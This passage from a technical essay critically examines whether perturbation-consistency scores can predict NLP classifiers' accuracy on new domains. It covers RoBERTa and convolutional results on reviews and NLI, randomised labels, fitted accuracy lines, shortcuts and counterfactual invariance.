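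The results on MedNLI are much worse. For RoBERTa with SSMBA, the share of wrongly ordered pairs doubled, from 13.5% on MultiNLI to 27%, though Ng and colleagues call the losses for RoBERTa minor. For the convolutional networks, the score ordered only 54% to 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These networks may all have performed close to chance on clinical text, in which case their accuracies would differ mostly by luck and no score could rank them. The published results don't include the accuracies needed to check this.

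Random replacement showed almost no correlation for RoBERTa on MedNLI, with a τ of 0.012. According to the paper's text, the same was true on both medical datasets, but the reported τ for RoBERTa on Drugs.com is 0.776, higher than for EDA and backtranslation. The MedNLI results are therefore the main evidence for the paper's broader advice that the choice of perturbation matters more on distant domains.

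### Randomised training labels

The RoBERTa pools and the convolutional pool for NLI contain many classifiers that few people would want to use. At least 152 of the 332 RoBERTa classifiers for reviews were trained on partly random labels, since only 180 of the 540 combinations had no random labels. The same calculation for NLI gives at least 123 of the 213 RoBERTa classifiers and 526 of the 796 convolutional networks.

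Ng and colleagues explain most clearly in the 2022 version why they used randomised labels. They write that the labels were necessary to get a wide enough range of accuracies for most of the experiments, and that training with them makes a classifier less smooth, which was their term for less consistent. The 2023 paper omits both remarks. It describes randomised labels as a way to prevent overconfidence and rejects the view that they are an artificial training setting.

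The consistency score may mainly detect which classifiers learned from random labels. Suppose a training set contains the review "Great peeler, my mother loves hers" with a randomly assigned rating of one star. To reach 99% training accuracy, the classifier has to give this review one star while still rating other positive reviews highly. It can do so only by reacting to some accidental detail, such as the combination of "mother" and "hers". Memorising thousands of such exceptions makes a classifier change its predictions when small details change and also makes it less accurate, so consistency and accuracy would fall together.

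Training on random labels may especially harm a classifier's accuracy on new domains. *Understanding Domain Generalization* theoretically analyzes models with enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways. In its analysis, whether such a model learns spurious features, which correlate with the label only in the training data, depends jointly on how strong that correlation is and how many labels are wrong. The analysis doesn't cover consistency scores, but it suggests that classifiers trained on random labels may fail differently from ordinary weak classifiers.

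Ng and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that a setting can affect both the score and the accuracy, and they vary several settings to reduce it. They don't report τ separately for each rate of random labels, which would test for it directly, so what follows is an inference from their published figures.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much of τ the random labels could explain. Let c be the share of pairs whose two classifiers had different rates of random labels. Then

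τ = c × τ_different + (1 − c) × τ_same,

where τ_different and τ_same are the correlations for pairs with different rates and with the same rate. With three rates in a large pool, c is at most about 2/3, which happens when each rate is equally common. A score that perfectly detected the rate, in a pool where fewer random labels always meant higher accuracy, would have τ_different = 1. If it contained no other information, τ_same would be 0, and the overall τ would be about 0.67.

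Since τ_different can't exceed 1 and c can't exceed about 2/3, the formula also gives a minimum for the other part:

τ_same ≥ 3τ − 2.

For RoBERTa on reviews with SSMBA, τ = 0.829, so τ_same is at least about 0.49. The score must have correctly ordered at least 74% of the pairs with the same rate, so it did more than detect random labels. For RoBERTa on NLI with SSMBA, τ = 0.730, so τ_same is at least 0.19 and the score correctly ordered at least about 60% of these pairs. For the convolutional networks on NLI, 3τ − 2 is negative, so the formula does not show that the score did more than detect random labels. Their best Micro τ is 0.534, which is lower than a perfect detector of random labels could achieve without any other information.

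Even the result for RoBERTa on reviews doesn't show how the score would perform on normally trained classifiers. In many of the pairs with the same rate, both classifiers learned from random labels, and they might differ in how much they memorised. The pairs with no random labels could have a lower τ than the rest.

The best evidence against the objection comes from the convolutional pool for reviews, which contains no random labels. SSMBA still ordered 84% of that pool's pairs correctly. A separate test on images provides some further support, as Ng and colleagues found a Macro τ of 0.763 for 81 networks with standard training on ImageNet. Neither result shows how well the score ranks normally trained RoBERTa classifiers. The convolutional networks were not trained quite normally either, because their training stopped when training accuracy reached 99%, whereas developers usually stop when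 accuracy on held-out texts no longer improves.

### Choosing between similar classifiers

A wide range of accuracies makes a pool easier to rank. To see how much this matters, suppose that the score, after conversion to percentage points, equals a classifier's true accuracy plus a random error. Let s be the standard deviation of the accuracies in the pool and e the standard deviation of the error. If both follow a normal distribution,

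τ = (2/π) × arctan(s/e).

With an error of e = 1.5 points, the formula gives:

| Spread of accuracies, s (points) | τ | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 60 |

The rows of the table differ only in the pool of classifiers, and the score is equally precise in all of them. The lower half of the table describes a developer who has discarded the obvious failures and is left with five RoBERTa classifiers within a point or two of each other. For that developer, the published τ of 0.829 would be far too optimistic.

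The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is clear. If random labels were needed to widen the range of accuracies, as the 2022 version states, a pool without them would have a narrower range and probably a lower τ. The size of the drop depends on whether the score's errors are also smaller among normally trained classifiers, which nobody seems to have measured.

Part of the difficulty in ranking similar classifiers comes from the labelled data that researchers use as the truth. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 20% of the texts, a comparison on 2,000 labelled texts has a standard error of about √(0.20/2,000), or 1 percentage point. Two classifiers whose true accuracies differ by one point would then appear in the wrong order about 16% of the time, so even a score that always ranked them correctly would sometimes appear wrong.

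Choosing the worse of two similar classifiers also does little harm. A shop that picks a classifier with 69% accuracy over one with 70% gets one fewer correct rating in every hundred. The score is more useful for catching a bad candidate, such as a classifier whose training went wrong, and the wide pools used by Ng and colleagues are a fair test of that use.

No one seems to have replicated the text experiments in 2025 or 2026. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which discusses how studying a model's inner workings could help predict its behaviour, calls neighborhood invariance a promising direction but relies on the earlier results. A useful replication would train RoBERTa or a newer model only on correct labels, stop training in the usual way, and report τ separately for pairs whose accuracies differ by less than two points.

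A developer can run a small version of this test by scoring the candidate classifiers on a labelled domain that none of them was trained on. For example, the shop could check whether the score ranks its classifiers correctly on public toy reviews. It should use several such domains if it has only a few candidates. Five classifiers form only ten pairs, and a score unrelated to accuracy would order at least eight of them correctly about 12% of the time.

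## Estimating accuracy and comparing domains

Suppose a shop plans to read its customers' comments by hand if the classifier is right less than 65% of the time. To decide, it needs an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on those comments, not just a ranking of domains.

### From a score to an accuracy

Ng and colleagues convert the score μ into an accuracy with a straight line:

accuracy = a × μ + b.

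The calculation starts from reference classifiers with a known score and a known accuracy on the new domain. It picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. If g is the accuracy of a reference classifier and a bar marks an average over all of them,

a = Σ(μ − μ̄)(g − ḡ) / Σ(μ − μ̄)², and b = ḡ − a × μ̄.

Suppose three reference classifiers have scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on tool reviews, and accuracies of 52%, 58% and 64%. The average score is 0.80 and the average accuracy is 0.58. The first sum is 0.1 × 0.06 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.012 and the second is 0.02, so a = 0.6 and b = 0.58 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.10. For a classifier with a score of 0.85, the line predicts an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.61, so the shop would read the comments by hand.

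### How well the lines fit

Ng and colleagues fit a separate line for each combination of training and new domain and average the results. For reviews, each line is fit to about 270 RoBERTa classifiers or about 1,930 convolutional networks, all trained on the remaining eight product categories. Each cell of the table lists R², then the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Generator | Reviews, convolutional | Reviews, RoBERTa | NLI, convolutional | NLI, RoBERTa |
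|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.662 / 1.93 | 0.972 / 1.29 | 0.575 / 2.09 | 0.933 / 1.19 |
| EDA | 0.641 / 2.04 | 0.968 / 1.45 | 0.577 / 2.04 | 0.941 / 1.26 |
| Backtranslation | 0.550 / 2.99 | 0.961 / 1.47 | 0.509 / 2.11 | 0.944 / 1.07 |
| Random replacement | 0.409 / 2.64 | 0.967 / 1.27 | 0.451 / 2.20 | 0.890 / 1.70 |

For RoBERTa on reviews, the relation is close to linear in every case. With SSMBA, R² lies between 0.942 and 0.994 for all 90 combinations. For the convolutional networks, R² ranges from 0.458 to 0.848.

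The appendix contradicts some of the R² values for NLI, as it does some of the τ values. Its EDA values for RoBERTa average 0.71 instead of 0.941, and its values for backtranslation and random replacement are again identical for the two architectures. For RoBERTa on NLI, only SSMBA's 0.933 agrees with the appendix.

R² also seems to measure something other than the quality of the predictions, so the average error is the figure to use. For convolutional networks on reviews, backtranslation has a higher R² than random replacement but also a larger average error. This can happen if R² measures how closely each group of classifiers follows its own straight line, while the average error is measured from the line fitted to the other groups. A result on images supports this explanation. On photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, R² was 0.577 although the predictions were off by 31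 points on average. If R² had been calculated from those errors, the networks' accuracies would need a standard deviation of at least 48 points, and the largest possible value for percentages is 50.

Whether an average error of 1.3 or 2 points is good depends on how much the accuracies vary, which the paper doesn't report. The two measures together give a rough upper limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the accuracies is at most about

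1.25 × MAE / √(1 − R²).

This gives about 9 points for RoBERTa on reviews, 6 for RoBERTa on NLI and 4 for the convolutional networks on both tasks. Guessing the pool's average accuracy would miss by up to about 7, 4.5 and 3 points, respectively. The line is much more accurate than this guess for RoBERTa, whose pool has a wide range of accuracies partly because of the randomised training labels. For the convolutional networks, it only reduces the error from about 3 points to about 2.

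Ng and colleagues report R² but no average errors for the two medical datasets. On the medicine reviews, R² is between 0.884 and 0.941 for RoBERTa and between 0.277 and 0.584 for the convolutional networks. On the clinical sentence pairs of MedNLI, R² for RoBERTa is about 0.7 with three of the generators and 0.030 with random replacement. For the convolutional networks, it is at most 0.213 with any generator, so a fitted line would be almost useless for predicting their accuracy on MedNLI.

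### The labels behind the line

The ranking of classifiers needs no labels, but these accuracy estimates do, because the reference classifiers' accuracies come from labels on the new domain.

Anyone who has those labels can use them to measure the accuracy of the classifier in question directly. The published average error is the distance between the line's prediction and this direct measurement, so the direct measurement has zero error by the study's own definition. The line would be useful in the unusual case where someone knows the reference classifiers' accuracies but can't see the labels. For example, a benchmark's organisers may keep the labels secret and publish only the accuracy of each entry.

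### Borrowing a line from another domain

A shop without labels for its tool comments could fit a line on a domain that has them, such as book reviews, and hope that it also holds for tools. If the borrowed line has slope a′ and intercept b′, and the correct line has a and b, the borrowed line's prediction is off by

(a′ − a) × μ + (b′ − b).

In the invented example, suppose the borrowed line has the correct slope of 0.6 but an intercept of 0.04 instead of 0.10. For the classifier with a score of 0.85, it predicts an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.04 = 0.55, or 55%, when the actual accuracy is 61%. For a classifier with a score of 0.93, the correct line predicts 65.8% and the borrowed line 59.8%, and relying on the borrowed line would lead the shop to read all its comments by hand unnecessarily.

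Ng and colleagues don't test borrowed lines on text, but their image results may include such a test. All their ImageNet networks share one training domain, so they can't have used their procedure for text, and they don't say what they used instead. The average error was 11.9 points on six ordinary sets of new images and 31 points on the misclassified photographs. Errors that large would be surprising if the line came from other networks' accuracies on the same images, so it more likely came from different images.

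The intercept can change when some labels become more or less common. Suppose a classifier is right about 75% of reviews with extreme ratings, with a consistency of 0.88, and about 35% of those with middling ratings, with a consistency of 0.80. If 80% of tool reviews are extreme, its accuracy on tools is 67% and its consistency is 0.864. If only 60% of pet reviews are extreme, its accuracy on pets is 59% and its consistency is 0.848. Accuracy is 8 points lower on pets, but with a slope of 0.6, the difference in consistency would predict a fall of only about 1 point.

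In a similar study of images, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) subtract a network's average consistency from its accuracy. If the slope were 1, this difference would be the intercept. However, their consistency score also includes changes in confidence. They warn that the difference guarantees nothing about accuracy. On one set of retinal scans, the difference was strongly negative, and correcting for differences in label frequency between the training and test data removed about 40% of it.

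Lines from several labelled domains are safer than a line from one, but only up to a point. Suppose the slope is the same everywhere and the intercepts vary between domains with a standard deviation of s. If the user averages the intercepts of k domains, the error on a new domain has a standard deviation of

s × √(1 + 1/k).

With s = 3 points, the error is 4.2 points when using a line from one other domain and 3.2 points when using the average of nine domains' lines. Adding more labelled domains can't bring it below 3 points. A user can estimate the error by leaving out each labelled domain in turn, predicting its accuracies from the other domains' lines, and comparing the predictions with the true accuracies.

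*To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) predicts how much accuracy a language-processing model loses on a new domain without using any labels from that domain. Sentiment classification is one of its tasks. It compares predictions based on how different the two domains' texts are, how confident the model is, and reverse classification accuracy, which is measured by training a second model on the first one's predictions for the new texts and testing it on the old, labelled ones. The paper's setting is closer to the shop's than the fitted line's is.

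### One classifier on several domains

In an appendix, Ng and colleagues tested whether the score shows which domains a single classifier does worst on. For each classifier, they ranked the nine domains it wasn't trained on, once by consistency score and once by accuracy, and compared the two rankings. The table shows Kendall's τ, averaged over the classifiers.

| Generator | Reviews, convolutional | Reviews, RoBERTa | NLI, convolutional | NLI, RoBERTa |
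|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
| EDA | 0.431 | 0.266 | 0.102 | 0.335 |
| Backtranslation | 0.505 | 0.245 | 0.089 | 0.333 |
| Random replacement | 0.570 | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.440 |

With SSMBA, the score ranked 91% of pairs of RoBERTa review classifiers correctly on a given domain. For a given RoBERTa classifier, it ranked only 50.5% of pairs of domains correctly, about the same as chance. The best result in the table for ranking domains, 0.570, corresponds to 78.5% of pairs ranked correctly.

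These figures are noisy. With nine domains and a score unrelated to accuracy, a single classifier's τ has a standard deviation of 0.27. Averaging over hundreds of classifiers removes only part of this noise, because all the tests use the same ten domains. The difference between 0.245 and 0.266 is too small to be meaningful, and larger differences could also come from one or two unusual domains.

Surprisingly, SSMBA is the worst generator in every column, while random replacement, the crudest, is the best in three of them. Random replacement changes the same share of tokens in every domain. SSMBA's language model restores more of the original words where the text is predictable, so its perturbations may be milder in some domains than in others. Differences in score between domains would then partly reflect how predictable the text is. Ng and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

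Their explanation is that each domain has its own best level of consistency, and a classifier's accuracy depends on how far its consistency is from that level. Suppose the best level is 0.95 for tool reviews and 0.88 for film reviews. A classifier that scores 0.90 on tools and 0.86 on films is 0.05 below the best level for tools but only 0.02 below it for films, so it may be more accurate on films despite its lower consistency there. When we compare several classifiers on one domain, we subtract the same level from all their scores, so their order stays the same.

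This amounts to saying that the intercept differs between domains. If μ* is the best level for a domain and accuracy is c + a × (μ − μ*), then

b = c − a × μ*.

With a slope of 0.6, the intercepts of 0.10 and 0.04 in the earlier example correspond to best levels that differ by 0.10. Ng and colleagues didn't measure the best level for any domain, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Differences in text length, label frequencies or the share of perturbations that change the label would also shift the intercept.

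### NLI models and reworded hypotheses

In one study of NLI models, consistency appears at first to rise and fall with accuracy across domains. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested six models trained on MultiNLI, including RoBERTa and three sizes of DeBERTa, a similar model. The mutual-entailment test in Arakelyan's thesis comes from this study.

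The new domains were SNLI, whose sentence pairs describe photographs, and ANLI, which people wrote in three rounds to mislead NLI models. For each pair that a model had labelled correctly, a language model produced five rewordings of the hypothesis, all of which passed the mutual-entailment test. Two people checked 100 rewordings and found 99% equivalent to the originals.

Arakelyan and colleagues counted the pairs for which at least one of the five rewordings changed the model's answer. The share was 12.9% on MultiNLI and 23.7% on the new domains. The second figure is an average weighted by the size of the datasets, and SNLI supplies 10,000 of the 13,200 pairs. The separate results differ widely:

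| Dataset | Average accuracy (%) | Pairs with a changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 89.9 | 12.9 |
| SNLI | 86.7 | 16.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45.3 | 41.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 31.6 | 48.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.0 | 48.2 |

On average, the six models change their answers more often on datasets where they are less accurate, and ranking the five datasets from fewest changed answers to most gives the same order as ranking them from highest accuracy to lowest. The published results for each model also allow comparisons between pairs of datasets. Five datasets form ten pairs, so the six models provide 60 comparisons. In 56 of them, the model is more accurate on the dataset where it changes fewer answers.

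However, 36 of these comparisons are between datasets whose accuracies differ by at least 35 points. All four mistakes are in comparisons between rounds of ANLI. Between rounds 2 and 3, where no model's accuracy differs by more than 3.4 points, the order is right for three models and wrong for three. All the models change fewer answers on MultiNLI than on SNLI, which is the right order even though the accuracies differ by only 2 to 4 points, but the models were trained on MultiNLI. Accuracy typically falls by three or four points when a model moves to a new Amazon category or MultiNLI genre, so most comparisons among these domains are probably between similar accuracies, which are harder to order.

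A user also could not compute the share of changed answers on a new domain without labels, because Arakelyan and colleagues included only pairs that the model had answered correctly. They counted a pair as changed if at least one of its five rewordings changed the answer. A share of 12.9% therefore means that between 2.6% and 12.9% of the individual rewordings changed the answer, and a share of 23.7% means that between 4.7% and 23.7% did. These ranges overlap, so the average agreement could in principle differ much less between the domains than the published shares do.

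Even a clear fall in average consistency outside the training domain doesn't imply that the score can order the new domains. An invented NLI classifier trained on fiction shows why:

| Domain | Consistency score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction (training domain) | 0.93 | 84 |
| Letters | 0.90 | 80 |
| Travel guides | 0.89 | 78 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.88 | 82 |
| Government reports | 0.87 | 81 |

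Both columns are lower for each new domain than for fiction. The average score falls from 0.93 to 0.885 and the average accuracy from 84% to about 80%. But among the four new domains, the score puts only two of the six pairs in the right order. Someone who used it to choose which domain to label first would pick government reports, where the classifier is second most accurate. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains* (2025) similarly notes that an estimate may correlate with accuracy overall, but that it is unclear whether users can tell from it which datasets a model will do better on.

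A consistency score can also be lower because the perturbations make the classifier more accurate. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) describes a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets and applied to 5,000 Yelp business reviews. The classifier gave between 11.5% and 17.7% of language models' paraphrases a different label from the original review, yet it was more accurate on the paraphrases. The paper suggests that paraphrasing removes unusual phrasing and formatting, which makes the reviews more like the classifier's training data.

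Suppose paraphrasing the inputs changes 15% of the predictions and raises accuracy from 85% to 86%. With only two labels, and paraphrases that keep the sentiment, each change either corrects a mistake or makes a new one, so the paraphrases corrected 8% of the predictions and made 7% wrong. A consistency score counts both kinds of change the same way. If reviewers in one domain write more oddly than in another, the balance between corrections and new mistakes may differ, and two domains with equal scores could have different accuracies.

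### Labelling a small sample instead

The alternative to a fitted line is to label n random texts from the new domain and count how often the classifier is right. If its accuracy is p, this estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, or exactly √(2/π). The number of labels that gives the same average error as the line is therefore

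n = (2/π) × p(1 − p) / MAE²,

with MAE as a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02. The table assumes an accuracy of 70%, and shows the generators with the smallest and the largest average error.

| Classifiers | Smallest error (points) | Labels for the same error | Largest error (points) | Labels for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 1.27 | 830 | 1.47 | 620 |
| Reviews, convolutional | 1.93 | 360 | 2.99 | 150 |
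| NLI, RoBERTa | 1.07 | 1,170 | 1.70 | 460 |
| NLI, convolutional | 2.04 | 320 | 2.20 | 280 |

These numbers fall by about a quarter if the true accuracy is 80% and rise by about a seventh if it is 60%. At half a minute per text, labeling 360 texts takes three hours and labeling 830 takes about seven.

Fitting the line also requires labels. A labelled set of 2,000 texts, the size of the toy-review test set and of each MultiNLI genre's test set, gives a direct estimate of accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points, smaller than any error in the table. Even the 200 labels from the audit of the perturbations give an average error of 2.6 points, about the same as the line's error for convolutional networks on reviews with random replacement.

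A borrowed line can still add something to a small labelled sample. Suppose the user has found, by leaving out labelled domains in turn, that borrowed lines are off by a standard deviation of 4 points. A direct estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the two errors are independent and neither estimate is biased, an average that weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error has a standard error of

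1/√(1/4² + 1/4.6²) = 3.0 points.

Reaching 3.0 points with labels alone would take about 230 of them, so the borrowed line saves the user about an hour of labelling.

A few labels from each domain are also hard to beat for comparing domains. If a classifier's accuracy is about 70% and differs by 4 points between two domains, 50 labels from each order them correctly about 67% of the time, and 200 labels from each do so about 81% of the time. The best generator for RoBERTa ordered 63% of domain pairs correctly on reviews and 72% on NLI.

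## Stable predictions that are wrong

A classifier that gives every text the same label has a consistency score of 1, whatever its accuracy. An NLI classifier that always predicts "neutral" is right about a third of the time on the MultiNLI genres, but would be right nearly every time in a domain where nearly all sentence pairs are neutral.

An ordinary classifier can behave much like this on texts that are very different from its training data.

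### Drifting toward one answer

As inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of neural networks tend to move toward a constant, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without reading the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, that is the set of probabilities c_j that minimises

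−Σ_j π_j log c_j,

where π_j is the share of training texts with label j. The minimum is at c_j = π_j. If 60% of the book reviews have five stars, a network that has drifted all the way gives five stars a probability of 0.60 for every text, and therefore predicts five stars for every text.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a small model to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the model could do this, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. This trend held across eight datasets, only one of which, a set of Amazon reviews, is text. The networks' internal representations of unfamiliar inputs were smaller in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of the input. The trend did not hold for some inputs, including adversarial ones.

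The three labels in MultiNLI are about equally common, so the constant gives each a probability of about 1/3. The predicted label then depends on small remaining differences between these probabilities. These differences might produce the same label every time or a different one for each version of a pair, so drift could raise or lower an NLI classifier's consistency.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that drifting to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than producing wildly wrong outputs, because a plausible constant raises less suspicion. The danger is greater with a consistency score, because drift can improve the score.

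### The hypersphere simulation

Ng and colleagues studied the effect of distance in an artificial task where they could control it. The task is to decide whether a point in 16-dimensional space lies inside or outside a sphere of radius 1. The training points cluster around the north pole. The new domains are clusters centred at 40 distances from it along the surface, up to the south pole.

They trained 200 small networks, each with one hidden layer of 16 units, on data with between 0 and 30% random labels. They then moved each test point slightly in ten random ways, computed the consistency scores, and calculated τ between score and accuracy at each distance.

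Near the training data, τ was high, but it fell to about 0 at a distance of π/4, a quarter of the way to the opposite pole, and was negative beyond that. Choosing the most consistent network for a distant cluster would therefore be worse than choosing at random. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold, showed almost the same pattern.

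If a classifier gives one answer for a whole distant cluster, that explains why the correlation disappears but not why it becomes negative, for which a rough calculation suggests a reason. Near the pole the surface is almost flat, so a network can do well by learning a flat boundary and labelling everything below it as inside. The centre of a cluster at π/4 is about 3.6 standard deviations below the best such boundary, so the network labels almost every point there as inside. But if the points vary by the published variance of 0.005 in each of the 16 dimensions, about 71% of them are outside, because random steps in many dimensions mostly lead outward. A network that has learned the flat boundary well is then almost perfectly consistent but only 29% accurate, while one that has learned it badly is less consistent and more accurate.

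Text has no comparable scale of distance. The score came closest to this failure on MedNLI, where it ranked the convolutional networks little better than chance. The τ for consistency was not negative on either medical dataset, and Ng and colleagues conclude that even these texts may be closer to the training domains than one would assume.

### Shortcuts

A classifier can also be stable and wrong on texts that look familiar if it has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose the book reviews in a training set mention a publisher called Kestrel, and nearly all of those reviews have five stars. A classifier may learn to give five stars whenever it finds the name. If Kestrel also makes poor kitchen tools, the classifier will be wrong about their reviews.

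Perturbations may hardly affect this shortcut. EDA can't replace a name that has no synonyms in WordNet, and swapping or inserting words leaves the name in the text. Of EDA's four operations, only deletion removes the name, so at a strength of 10% it disappears from 2.5% of the copies. With ten copies of each review, a classifier that looks only at the name would score about 0.98 on these reviews.

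The best-known shortcut in NLI is to read only the hypothesis. A score based only on perturbed premises can't detect this. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced the shortcut to the habits of crowd workers. They often removed details such as gender or number from the premise to write an entailed hypothesis. They often added a purpose to write a neutral one, and sometimes added "not" to write a contradiction. A simple classifier could therefore predict many labels without the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued that an interesting NLI task should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

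Another shortcut is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. It works for many pairs, but "The curator thanked the guard" does not entail "The guard thanked the curator." Replacing a word in one sentence reduces the overlap, so a consistency score may reveal this shortcut. Swapping words within a sentence doesn't change the overlap, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut will make the same prediction even if the swap changes the correct label.

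Later work has shown that NLI models do not simply ignore the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on full pairs, which reached 91%. They then took 300 pairs that were likely to contain shortcuts and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. The model trained on full pairs labeled about 73% of the rewritten pairs correctly, so it was usually using the premise. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, on neutral pairs that had become entailments.

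Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested more models and datasets with an automatic method. They replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random, which almost always makes the correct label neutral, and counted how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changed. They found that models trained on full pairs can still rely on the hypothesis, and that this depends mainly on the data.

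The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high accuracies for hypothesis-only classifiers on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some patterns.

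### Counterfactual invariance

To rule out a shortcut, a classifier must be stable under the particular change that affects it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this requirement precisely. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the brand of a product. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

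f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

The classifier that checks for "Kestrel" fails this test, despite its EDA score of 0.98. But the classifier that always predicts "neutral" passes it, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

How invariance relates to accuracy on a new domain depends on whether the label influenced the text or the text influenced the label. Veitch and colleagues call the first case anti-causal. For example, reviewers write to explain their ratings, and the crowd workers for MultiNLI wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. In the causal case, the text comes first, as when people read a review and then vote on whether it was helpful.

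In the anti-causal case, the predictions of an invariant classifier are independent of Z among texts with the same label. Its accuracy is

Σ_y P(Y = y) × P(f(X) = y | Y = y),

and the second factor is the same for every brand. If another domain has the same label frequencies but different brands get the good reviews, the accuracy doesn't change.

For example, suppose reviews are either positive or negative, and an invariant classifier labels 90% of each correctly, whatever the brand. A second classifier also uses the brand's reputation, and correctly labels 98% of the reviews that match the reputation and 60% of those that don't. If 80% of the training reviews match, its accuracy on them is 90.4%, slightly better than the invariant classifier's. In a new domain where only 30% match, its accuracy falls to 71.4%, while the invariant classifier's is still 90%.

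The causal case needs more assumptions. Suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily, so that product type is a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness. An invariant classifier's predictions are then independent of sentiment overall, rather than within each label. Its advantage carries over to a new domain only if sentiment has no real effect on helpfulness and the effect of product type adds to that of the text. If the two interact, the same text features can relate to helpfulness differently in each domain.

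When the conditions hold, the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss in the training domain also has the lowest loss of all invariant classifiers in the new domain. The theorem concerns domains with the same label frequencies that differ only in the non-causal link between Z and the label. A consistency score is meant to predict accuracy, but the theorem doesn't imply that the more stable of two imperfect classifiers is more accurate. Invariance can also discard useful information. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, and the extra detail makes those reviews more helpful, a helpfulness classifier that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail.

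Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT with a penalty for predictions that depend on Z, either within each label or overall. In one experiment, they marked common words in clothing reviews, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", so that the marks were related to the rating. They then switched the marks and measured how many predictions changed. The within-label penalty, which is the right one for reviews, reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, while the overall penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best.

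They also trained classifiers on real reviews and varied how strongly sentiment was related to the label in the test data. Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell sharply as this relation changed, and it fell below chance on the helpfulness task. The penalty that matched the causal direction improved accuracy in the new domains but lowered it somewhat in the training domain. In the anti-causal task, the wrong penalty made the classifiers more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

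On MultiNLI, Z was the presence of a negation word such as "not". The within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with little effect on overall accuracy. But when the penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, and its accuracy on the worst combination was 0.

### Training for stability

Developers often train classifiers on perturbed texts to make them more stable. This could raise the consistency score without an equal gain in accuracy.

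Ng and colleagues looked for this problem in images by comparing networks trained with and without random flips and crops. When they also used flips and crops to compute the score, Macro τ was 0.608 for the networks trained with them and 0.620 for the others. With three other kinds of alteration, τ was slightly higher for the networks trained with flips and crops. So the score ranked the networks about equally well in both groups.

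The results for ImageNet are less reassuring. τ was 0.763 for the networks with standard training but 0.650 for 74 networks trained with augmentations or other methods for making them robust, which means that about 88% of pairs were correctly ordered in the first group and 83% in the second.

The flip-and-crop test ranked each group separately. Ranking a pool that contains both kinds of classifier is harder, because training on perturbed inputs may raise the scores of only some of them. Ng and colleagues did not run either test on text. Training on EDA copies made the convolutional networks less accurate on new Amazon categories. If it also made them more consistent under EDA, the less accurate networks would get higher EDA-based scores.

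Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found something similar for NLI in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms, then attacked the models in two ways. The synonym attack looks for replacements that change the prediction, although the label should stay the same. The antonym attack looks for a replacement that should change the label but leaves the prediction unchanged. One example replaces "employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis, and BERT still predicts entailment with 99.5% confidence.

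| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Synonym attack succeeds (%) | Antonym attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, with synonyms | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, with synonyms | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |

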